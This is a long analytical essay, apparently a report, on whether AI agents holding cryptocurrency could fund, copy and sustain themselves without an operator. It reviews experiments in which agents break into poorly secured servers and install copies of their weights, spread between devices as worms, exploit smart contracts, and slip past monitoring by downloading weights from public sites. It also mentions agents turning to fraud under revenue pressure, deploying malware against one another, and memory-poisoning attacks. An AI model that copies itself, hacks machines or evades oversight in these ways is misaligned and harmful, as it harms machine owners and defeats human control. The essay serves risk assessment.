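Agents can also be tricked more directly. Researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation planted false memories in crypto agents so that payments went to an attacker's address, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks*. Such attacks endanger the agents' owners, but they would also be a problem for an agent trying to survive by itself, because no bank would refund its stolen money and it would have no maintainers to move what was left.

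### Objections to the argument

Marino and Juels discuss three objections to their own position, and say that such views are often reasonable.

Marino and Juels accept the objection that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges that swap crypto for ordinary money can check identities, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and investigators can trace payments through the public record. The fork over The DAO and the escape hatches in some contracts are also gaps. Marino and Juels reply that the gaps make the harms milder, and that their proposed safeguards often rely on these gaps.

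This concession weakens their claim that the harms are "categorically" different from earlier AI harms. If the gaps are wide, the difference is one of degree, in that agents' misdeeds are harder to prevent and reverse on a blockchain than elsewhere. How wide the gaps are depends on what the agent needs. An agent that has to pay for things in dollars will eventually face an identity check, while one that earns, saves and rents its computing power in Bitcoin might never face one.

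The same properties can also restrain agents. Allen and colleagues, who include Juels, suggest adapting the methods that cryptocurrencies use to penalise bad behaviour. For example, a contract could hold an agent's deposit and confiscate it if the agent broke a rule. The agent could not reverse the penalty, just as a victim cannot reverse a payment to a scammer. But this would work only on agents that had put up a deposit, and an agent built for crime would have no reason to do so.

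Another objection is that people exaggerate the risks of agents making mistakes, serving criminals or pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and that better training might make all of these manageable. Marino and Juels accept that this could be right and don't try to refute it. But training is a weak defence against misuse, since a criminal can choose a model that does what he asks. Agents can also do damage by mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did when a gap in its memory led it to give away $441,000 in tokens.

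The strongest objection is that these are familiar crypto crimes, now committed by AI agents. Forsage, for example, took people's money without AI. Marino and Juels answer that agents add something new because they can operate at large scale, tend to make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals such as acquiring money, and can develop dangerous capabilities.

That answer is more convincing for sovereignty than for immutability. A contract written by a person is just as permanent as one written by an agent, so immutability is no worse with AI, except that agents could produce many more contracts. With sovereignty, there is a larger difference between people and agents. A human scammer can usually open a bank account too, and the police can arrest him. An agent with nobody behind it couldn't pass a bank's identity check without a stolen identity or a human accomplice, so crypto may be the only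 money it could hold by itself. For agents with owners, such as Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and the one in the pyramid-scheme example, a wallet mostly makes familiar kinds of loss quicker and harder to reverse.

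## Whether an agent can earn its own running costs

The warning's second premise is that an agent with no operator to fund it could earn enough to keep itself running. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could do this for long in realistic conditions. Models have become much better at paid work since then, so the premise is more plausible now. But besides doing the work, an agent has to find customers, collect its fees and spend less than it earns.

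### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues express the premise as an inequality. Over a chosen period, such as a week, an agent supports itself if:

> expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Expected revenue is what the agent would take in on average, allowing for good and bad luck. The five costs are:

- **Inference:** running the language model.
- **Tools:** outside services that charge for use, such as the importer's two-cent weather forecasts.
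- **Cloud:** renting a server and storage for the agent's software and files.
- **Transaction fees:** the charges for making payments on a blockchain.
- **Retries:** money wasted on attempts that fail and have to start again.

The paper cites the AI company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. It also cites a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who wrote that an agent he built had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. An agent with that income and those running costs would have roughly $32 left at the end of the week.

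The dollar an hour probably covers only inference, so the $32 surplus, which comes to 19 cents an hour, would have to pay for the other four items. That might cover a small rented server, but probably not regular use of paid tools. A 16% fall in income would eliminate the surplus even before those expenses.

The calculation also combines one company's costs with another person's income. Benavides's agent may have cost much less than $168, since writing 2,000 short posts need not keep a model running all week. But each post earned only about ten cents, and one good week does not show that readers would return for the next 2,000. The money also came through a publishing platform, which would usually pay a named person or company, so Benavides may have supplied a named payee that an agent by itself would lack.

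A better model can do more valuable work, but it costs more. Model companies charge by the token, which here means a fragment of text, not a crypto asset. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model cost an average of $6.72 per task on a difficult coding test, enough to run MiniMax's model for nearly seven hours. At its maximum effort setting, the average rose to $44.70, and the score was lower than at a cheaper setting. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it took $12.82 per task to nearly match the score Fable achieved at $6.72. An agent trying to stay solvent would therefore have to learn what each kind of job costs to finish, because it couldn't reliably predict that from token prices alone.

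### Freelance work

Selling work online is the most obvious way for an agent to earn money honestly. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can do such work well enough, using 240 projects from professionals on the freelancing site Upwork, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large projects raise the average price to $632.60.

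The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three trained evaluators compare their work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the test came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest figures, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

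The table estimates what an agent could earn per attempt, based on these rates. It assumes that clients pay an agent what they would pay a human for acceptable work, and nothing for the rest.

| Agent | Automation rate | Average income from a $632.60 project | Average income from a $200 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
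| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

The testers let the 2025 agents spend up to $30 on each project and Fable 5 up to $150. Both limits are higher than the average income in the table, so those agents could easily have lost money, although most of Fable 5's projects cost less than its limit. If Fable 5.2 spent $150 on every attempt, it would make $111 on a project of average price but lose $67 on a $200 one. By these figures, freelancing has gone from a near-certain loss for an AI agent to a possible profit in just over a year.

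The agent would have to win the job first. The RLI leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, and a freelancer who can't discuss the brief or handle complaints won't get much work. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the RLI and similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

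At a 41.3% success rate, almost six in ten clients would receive work they could reasonably reject, and the agent would soon collect bad reviews. To avoid them by submitting only good work, it would have to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. When the judge assessed two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge that never opened the 3D file would miss this. An agent inspecting its own work would be prone to the same mistakes.

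Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on the organisation's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent doesn't have to meet that standard to survive, though, just as a mediocre freelancer with low expenses can stay in business for years.

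Competition is probably a bigger obstacle than quality. The prices in the table are what clients paid people. Once Fable 5.2 can produce an acceptable logo, a client can ask it for one directly and has little reason to pay an anonymous agent $200. The price should then fall towards the cost of running the model, leaving the agent almost no margin. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for a lot of work. To cover its running costs, an agent would have to offer something that customers couldn't easily get from the same model themselves, such as a useful collection of data or an established audience.

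### What longer tasks say about profit

The IC3 survey measures agents' progress by their time horizons, a statistic from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The survey gives a doubling time of seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

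Longer horizons should help an agent earn money, since clients usually pay more for longer jobs and an agent that can work unaided for days doesn't need a human partner. But they are a poor guide to success at freelancing. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the RLI did not fall as the human working time rose. The models failed at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. More than half the RLI projects took a person less than 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon should pass on most of those if length were what made them hard, yet the best automation rate is 41.3%.

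A time horizon also doesn't include a price. A model may complete a 20-hour job half the time and still lose money if each attempt costs more than half the fee. Some failures cost far more than a fee, as Lobstar Wilde's did, and an agent that empties its wallet even once can't pay its running costs unless somebody refills it. Qu and colleagues warn that small errors build up over a long run because agents treat their own earlier output as reliable.

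### Theft from smart contracts

An agent could also steal. Smart contracts are an attractive target because many hold money and have public code, and a flaw may let an attacker take the money without deceiving anyone. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security expert Schneier (2025) calls them "a dumb idea" because they remove the human steps that would otherwise provide some security.

He was commenting on a study on Anthropic's website, in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI agents could take from smart contracts. They ran the attacks only on simulated copies of blockchains. They tested the agents on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Because a model might have read about an attack during training, they looked separately at 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet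 4.5 and GPT-5 between them exploited 19 of these, for a simulated total of up to $4.6 million.

That figure is revenue and is a poor guide to profit. The agents attacked contracts the researchers already knew were vulnerable, whereas a thief also has to pay to search the secure ones. The total also depends heavily on luck, since two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the money.

A second experiment came closer to a thief's real position. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, which together would have yielded $3,694. GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two to run, and its bill came to $3,476:

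| | Total | Per contract checked | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Cost of using GPT-5 | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Difference | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

The margin was about 6% of revenue, before server costs and transaction fees. It was also an average over many failures, so an agent with little money could run out before its first success. An agent that started with $500 could check about 410 contracts. The study found about one flaw per 1,425 contracts, so the agent would have about a one in four chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, it would need to start with more than $5,000.

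An agent would also have to compete with others for the same money. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. In the other case, an anonymous well-meaning hacker removed the money and returned it to its owners. That flaw was worth about $2,500 at the time of the experiment but would have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier.

These figures come from models now more than a year old and probably understate what current models could steal for the same money. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. If GPT-5's total cost fell by 70% and its revenue stayed the same, its profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650. Xiao and colleagues also found that simulated revenue from the 2025 contracts had doubled every 1.3 months over the preceding year, though they expected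 this growth to level off.

But cheap searches also help defenders. A developer can pay the same $1.22 to check a contract before publishing it, and has only one contract to protect, while a thief must search thousands. Zcash's developers, for example, fixed the flaw that Claude Opus 4.8 helped to find. As more developers run these checks, thieves may find fewer easy flaws, however good their models are.

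An agent that steals may also struggle to get the best model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse for hacking, and organisations that want Mythos for security work have to apply for it. An anonymous agent would have to get round the safeguards or use another model.

Agents could steal from individuals as well as from smart contracts. In The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026), Ryan Kirkley, who runs the company Global Settlement Network, argues that hacking a person worth $20,000 used to take too much effort, but an agent can now go after everyone. He gives no figures, though the principle is sound, because when each attempt costs a dollar or two, a thief can profit from targets that were once too small.

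An agent could turn to crime without being designed for it. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent told to maximise revenue might discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. They think training a model to respect the law would make this less likely but could not rule it out, because the financial pressure would last as long as the agent ran. That pressure could be considerable, since the profit margins on honest work look thin.

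### Whether a small profit would be enough

The main objection to the second premise is that an agent will cost more to run than it can earn. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term, but reply that an agent could specialise in one profitable kind of work or operate only when it can make money.

The arithmetic supports the second point. An idle agent spends nothing on inference, and holding crypto costs nothing. If the agent used MiniMax's model for ten hours a week instead of 168, its weekly bill would fall from $168 to $10, and $200 would last 20 weeks, not counting the cost of the server. The agent might avoid the server cost too if someone else's program could restart it when a job came in.

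A specialist agent could beat the average success rate, since the successes in the early RLI results were concentrated in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos and report writing. But other agents would compete in the same areas, and clients could most easily use a model themselves for this work. Qu and colleagues expect running costs to fall, which would make more kinds of work viable, but every competitor's costs would fall too. They also say that profitable opportunities fade and that agents still can't reliably revise their own strategies. An agent with one good niche might therefore do well for a few months and then fail to find another.

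Trading is an alternative, but the IC3 study of agent trading platforms found little clear evidence that agents there trade by themselves. So far the largest sums have come from publicity. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following, became rich through crypto tokens, and Lobstar Wilde's publicity brought it more than $300,000 within days. At $168 a week, $300,000 would keep an agent running for 34 years without earning anything more. The best evidence that agents can cover their running costs therefore comes from agents that profited from novelty and speculation, and few later agents are likely to do so on the same scale.

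An agent that only broke even would also have no money to grow. With the $32 weekly surplus from the blog example and no other costs, an agent would need more than five weeks to save for a second copy's first week of inference, and the copy would then have to find its own readers.

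## Whether an agent can copy itself to other machines

The five weeks of saving in the blog example assume that the agent pays for its copy's computing. If it put the copy on a machine it had broken into, it would pay nothing. The warning's third premise, that an agent can copy itself to machines its operator does not control, covers both renting and breaking in. Experiments since May 2026 give good evidence that agents can copy themselves by breaking in, at least where security is poor. There is much less evidence about renting, which requires a wallet.

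### What the agent copies, and where to

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a separate working copy of itself without human help. How hard this is depends partly on what it copies. An agent's instructions, notes on past work and harness may fit in a few small files. The language model is far bigger because it consists of billions of numbers learned in training, called weights or parameters. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model with 122 billion parameters, takes up about 119 gigabytes. Running a model of that size at a useful speed also requires powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which most computers lack.

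The easy way for an agent to copy itself is to copy only its small files and have the new copy use the same company's model as the original. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of OpenClaw agents, which consist of a handful of text files and an open-source harness. Such an agent could run almost anywhere, but each copy would need access to a model. Somebody has to pay for that access, and the model company can withdraw it.

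A copy that has its own weights can run without a model company. But an agent can easily make such a copy only if the agent itself runs on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The weights of Claude and GPT stay on their companies' servers, so an agent that uses one of them would have to steal the weights or give the copy a different model. A copy with a different model would have the original's instructions and memory but would probably be less capable.

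Copying itself makes an agent harder to stop only if the copy is on another machine. To rent one, the agent has to pay a hosting company and may have to prove who it is. Hijacking a machine avoids the payment and identity check, but the agent has to find one and get past its security.

### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could start a live copy of themselves on the machine they were already using. The researchers had supplied a harness and told the models to do it. *Resource acquisition*, a reference page on AI governance, gives success rates of 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B. In a March 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 AI systems did the same, including some with models as small as 14 billion parameters.

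These results showed that fairly small, freely available systems can copy a model. They did not show that an agent could escape its operator, because the agents tested did not have to defeat any security or pay rent for machines.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader test, RepliBench, with 86 tasks in 20 families. They divided replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

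The score makes the model seem closer to success than it was, because it counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of passing. An agent trying to open an account under a false name might not get ten attempts.

The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites to obtain computing power. They struggled to pass identity checks, set up copies and keep access to the machines afterwards. AISI cautioned that a model might pass every component and still fail to carry out the whole sequence. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

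Allen and colleagues relied on the 2025 work when they wrote in the IC3 survey that copying to outside infrastructure was "out of reach". That claim was already out of date when they published it in June 2026, because a group at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had published a successful demonstration on 7 May. They left the claim in the August version.

### Palisade's full copies

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence at once. They built small web applications, each with one deliberate flaw, and put them on simulated machines with access to GPUs. They gave the agent a single instruction, to break into a named machine and install a full working copy of itself there, and no human help after that. The researchers tracked eight stages, four for breaking in and four for copying. They counted a run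 as a success only if the copied model answered requests on the new machine.

Agents using the open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, harness and instructions. Agents using Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well a strong model can break into a machine and set up another model, which isn't quite the same as copying itself.

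| Model running the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
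| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Some of these rates are based on only a few successes, so small differences between models mean little. But the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, and it took only nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The improvement came in the stages after the break-in. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run they did not refuse, so they had almost no room to improve at breaking in. They failed later, when transferring 119 gigabytes of weights and getting the model to work on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4.5 started the model's software in 26 runs but got answers from the model in only six. Opus 4.6 started it in 34 runs and got answers in 29. Setting up a copy is mostly system administration, a skill that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve.

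The refusals are a weak safeguard because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train them out. The models also refused inconsistently. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its first round of runs and in none of its second, which had a different target.

A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues launched new attacks from machines that an agent had set up, then repeated the process once more. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time in the first round of copying, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. At 6%, an agent would need about 17 attempts on average for each new copy. Failures would slow the spread but might not stop it, since an agent on a hijacked machine can keep trying without paying for computing power until it runs out of suitable targets or somebody notices.

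In those runs, the researchers' software usually launched the agent at each hop. The researchers also ran one chain without that help, on four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server. It broke into the American server, installed its weights and harness, passed on the instruction and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next one to the Indian server. Each target had a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

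This demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. When Air and colleagues had the agents launch their own successors in the simulated setting, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

### How far the result carries over to real networks

The test machines were much easier targets than most companies' servers. They had no web application firewalls and no software to detect intruders. Each application also contained the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, likened such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

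The agents didn't have to search for their targets either. In the four-country chain, the researchers had set up each machine to point to the next. An agent on the open internet would have to find badly protected machines with enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main obstacle, because only a small fraction of servers qualify.

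Moving a model between machines might also reveal the agent. Sending 119 gigabytes out of an office network is conspicuous, and so is a GPU that starts working all night. But the servers with GPUs belong to companies that use AI, and those companies move large models around every day. In some runs the agents instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for open-weight models, although nobody had suggested it. A defender looking only for large transfers from an infected machine would miss these downloads.

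Other work suggests that these limits will weaken. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can carry out sophisticated attacks from start to finish. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly in its own assessment. A model like this could handle harder targets than Palisade's, though this doesn't show that it could install itself on them.

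The shortage of GPUs may also matter less. CleverHans, a research lab, built a prototype computer worm that used an open-weight language model to spread by copying itself between machines. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted computers in 150 countries in 2017, relied on a particular flaw, so repairing that flaw stopped them. The lab's worm made a new plan for each machine it reached. It ran the model on machines that were powerful enough and could use weaker ones to reach others, so a weak office computer can help an agent spread without holding a full copy of it.

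That experiment also took place on an isolated network with common flaws. The researchers used a freely available model that they chose not to name, Scientific American reported.

In all these tests, people instructed the agents to spread. A criminal who released an agent on purpose would give the same instruction, so this doesn't matter for that threat. It matters a great deal for agents that might escape by themselves, because the tests don't establish whether models would try to replicate unasked. However, SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reported that Claude agents with conflicting goals once deployed such malware against each other in a test.

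Palisade's result is enough to refute the survey's description of self-copying as "out of reach". An agent can break into a poorly defended machine with a suitable GPU and install a complete copy of itself, which can then continue the process. Nobody has shown that such agents would find enough of these machines on the open internet to keep spreading. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory", which seems right, given that the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in under a year.

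Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules on autonomous replication as AI models became better at it. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, a 2024 revision turned it into a checkpoint that did not require them, and the 2026 version removed it from that threshold. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release. Air and colleagues also cite AISI's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

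### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

If GPU servers are too scarce, an agent might spread through household electronics. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of this idea. Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

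They first checked whether such devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 among them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to take over its next device would need three days. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so this test covered the hardware, not an agent's ability to spread.

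A single cheap device can run only a much smaller model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of the TV boxes. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed his rules at first, then tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One person's evening experiment is weak evidence, but a model that makes this kind of mistake would probably have trouble operating an unfamiliar computer.

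Zhou and Freeman then tested whether a model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware, the stage at which many of Palisade's agents had failed. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of device. This ability to adapt is the main advantage over ordinary malware, whose author has to prepare it for each type of device in advance.

The test closest to the whole process used a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself over and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an earlier and fairly large open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article also says that the model it installed had only eight billion parameters. As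 in Palisade's tests with Claude and GPT, a strong model was spreading a weaker one, which might not have been able to continue the job alone.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Successive copies could therefore become better at spreading without anyone retraining the model.

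Zhou and Freeman used the past rate of improvement to forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that real replicators might be possible soon after. The forecast is about performance on their simplified tests, so a model could meet it and still fail against devices with passwords.

The researchers expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet made up largely of TV boxes and cheap routers, reached roughly that size at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that two million devices would provide only as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. By Palisade's figures, renting that many GPUs costs $100 to $160 an hour. An agent that hijacked the devices would therefore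 gain very little computing power, but it would be spread across two million machines that no single company could shut down.

Critics thought the headline overstated the evidence. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers launched the agents with their own software, told them to spread, and left the target machines accessible without a login. Zhou and Freeman concede the last point. Saxton quotes them as calling their results an upper bound because of it and saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

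Kurtzer's most serious point is about the missing logins, because a real device might have stopped the worm at the login. The point is weakened by the fact that such devices are often insecure. Kimwolf got into two million of them without a language model. His complaint about the instructions matters less, for the same reason as in Palisade's tests.

In the Engadget feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat "less novel than it seems". Botnets such as Kimwolf support that view. A language model would add the ability to adapt to a device nobody had prepared for. At 0.39 tokens a second, though, it would adapt slowly, and a conventional worm aimed at one popular model of TV box would probably spread faster.

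### Renting a machine or breaking into one

Only one of the two routes to a new machine, renting, clearly calls for crypto. Many hosting companies require a named customer with a bank card, so a wallet is enough only if the agent can find a seller that accepts crypto and doesn't check identity. Otherwise, the agent would face the identity checks that the models in RepliBench struggled to pass.

Renting is also expensive for an agent that carries its own weights. Air and colleagues put the price of the GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent earning $200 a week could afford one copy at the lowest price, with $32 left over. Two H100s for the larger Qwen3.5-122B would cost $5 to $8 an hour, or at least $840 a week. An agent that copied only its harness could rent a much cheaper server, but would have to pay for access to a model.

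An agent that breaks into machines doesn't have to pay these bills, but it needs hacking skill and loses machines whenever their owners notice. All of Palisade's agents and the worms in the CleverHans and Anthropic tests spread this way, without needing a wallet.

The two routes can overlap. An agent might run its harness on a hijacked TV box and buy access to a strong model elsewhere, which would avoid the slow computing but require money again. It might also use stolen machines to earn crypto, then rent better ones. In both cases money would make the agent more capable, and if it lost that money, it would be limited to what it could run on the stolen machines.

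The experiments therefore support the third premise mainly in a form that has little to do with crypto. The press warned about an agent that earns money, rents a machine with it and starts a copy there that does the same. RepliBench tested parts of the rental route, but none of these experiments had an agent complete the whole sequence.

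## How an agent could come to run without an operator

Every agent in the copying experiments had people watching who could end the run. The warning's fourth premise is that some agent will run without anyone watching who can stop it, either because a person releases it on purpose or because it escapes. Allen and colleagues name both routes in the IC3 survey but don't say which is more likely. Artists and crypto developers have attempted versions of deliberate release since 2024. Evidence about escape comes mainly from accidents during the training and testing of AI models.

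### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that performance artist and researcher Andy Ayrey launched on X in June 2024, is still the usual example of an AI with its own fortune. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the chatbot ran on Meta's open-weight Llama 70B model, and Ayrey gave it "limited autonomy" to post.

Ayrey says the bot wrote its posts without his intervention, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, but people controlled its money. When the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024, any withdrawal needed approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*. That October, Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, offered to set up a wallet for the bot after noticing that someone else fully controlled its existing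 one. Ayrey also arranged a private sale of the bot's holdings of the token Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer held them responsibly, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*.

Accounts differ on whether Truth Terminal created GOAT, the token most closely linked to it, which was briefly valued at $1 billion. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says it did. But *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) credits the bot's fans, and the Collective Intelligence Project also describes the token as a response to the bot's posts. If fans created it, Truth Terminal showed that an AI can attract money, but not that it can run a business.

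The bot's own statements are not reliable evidence of whether it is independent. It has claimed to be a forest, and Ayrey told Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, "Truth Terminal claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things."

### Agents that lock their developers out

Truth Terminal's followers had to take Ayrey's word that he wasn't writing the posts. The developers of another agent on X, tee_hee_he, tried to remove this doubt by running it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, by the AI company Nous Research, explains that a developer who can reset an account's password can still take the account over. The program inside the TEE therefore generated the password itself. The account had no phone number attached, and its email address came from a provider that doesn't require a recovery address.

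*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a timed-release recovery window that kept developers from acting as the agent during the run but did not lock them out permanently. The experiment showed how developers can give up the power to speak for an agent or spend its money. It did not make the agent unstoppable, because a trusted execution environment (TEE) can't prevent someone from cutting its power.

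In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out TEEs, launched a more ambitious project called Spore.fun, a contest in which agents competed to survive and reproduce. Each agent issued its own crypto token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that didn't reproduce within a set period, such as 14 days, shut down. One of the project's rules was that "AI must be created only by AI", and Phala still advertises Spore.fun agents that "evolve without human intervention".

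Hu and Rong studied the experiment from January to April 2025, using the original agent's 17,214 posts, blockchain records and interviews with the developers. The agents produced 13 offspring over four generations of two, six, four and one. By 18 May only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Spore.fun's developers intervened more than the advertising suggests. They changed the launch procedure twice to protect later generations after other traders' bots ruined launches by buying up each new token as soon as it appeared. They also had a kill switch that could end any agent. The agents did not have to work out how to copy themselves, because once a token passed the threshold, a fixed routine created a wallet and a token for the child and copied the parent's settings. Spore.fun's copying is therefore poor evidence that an agent could move to a machine whose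 owner had not prepared for it.

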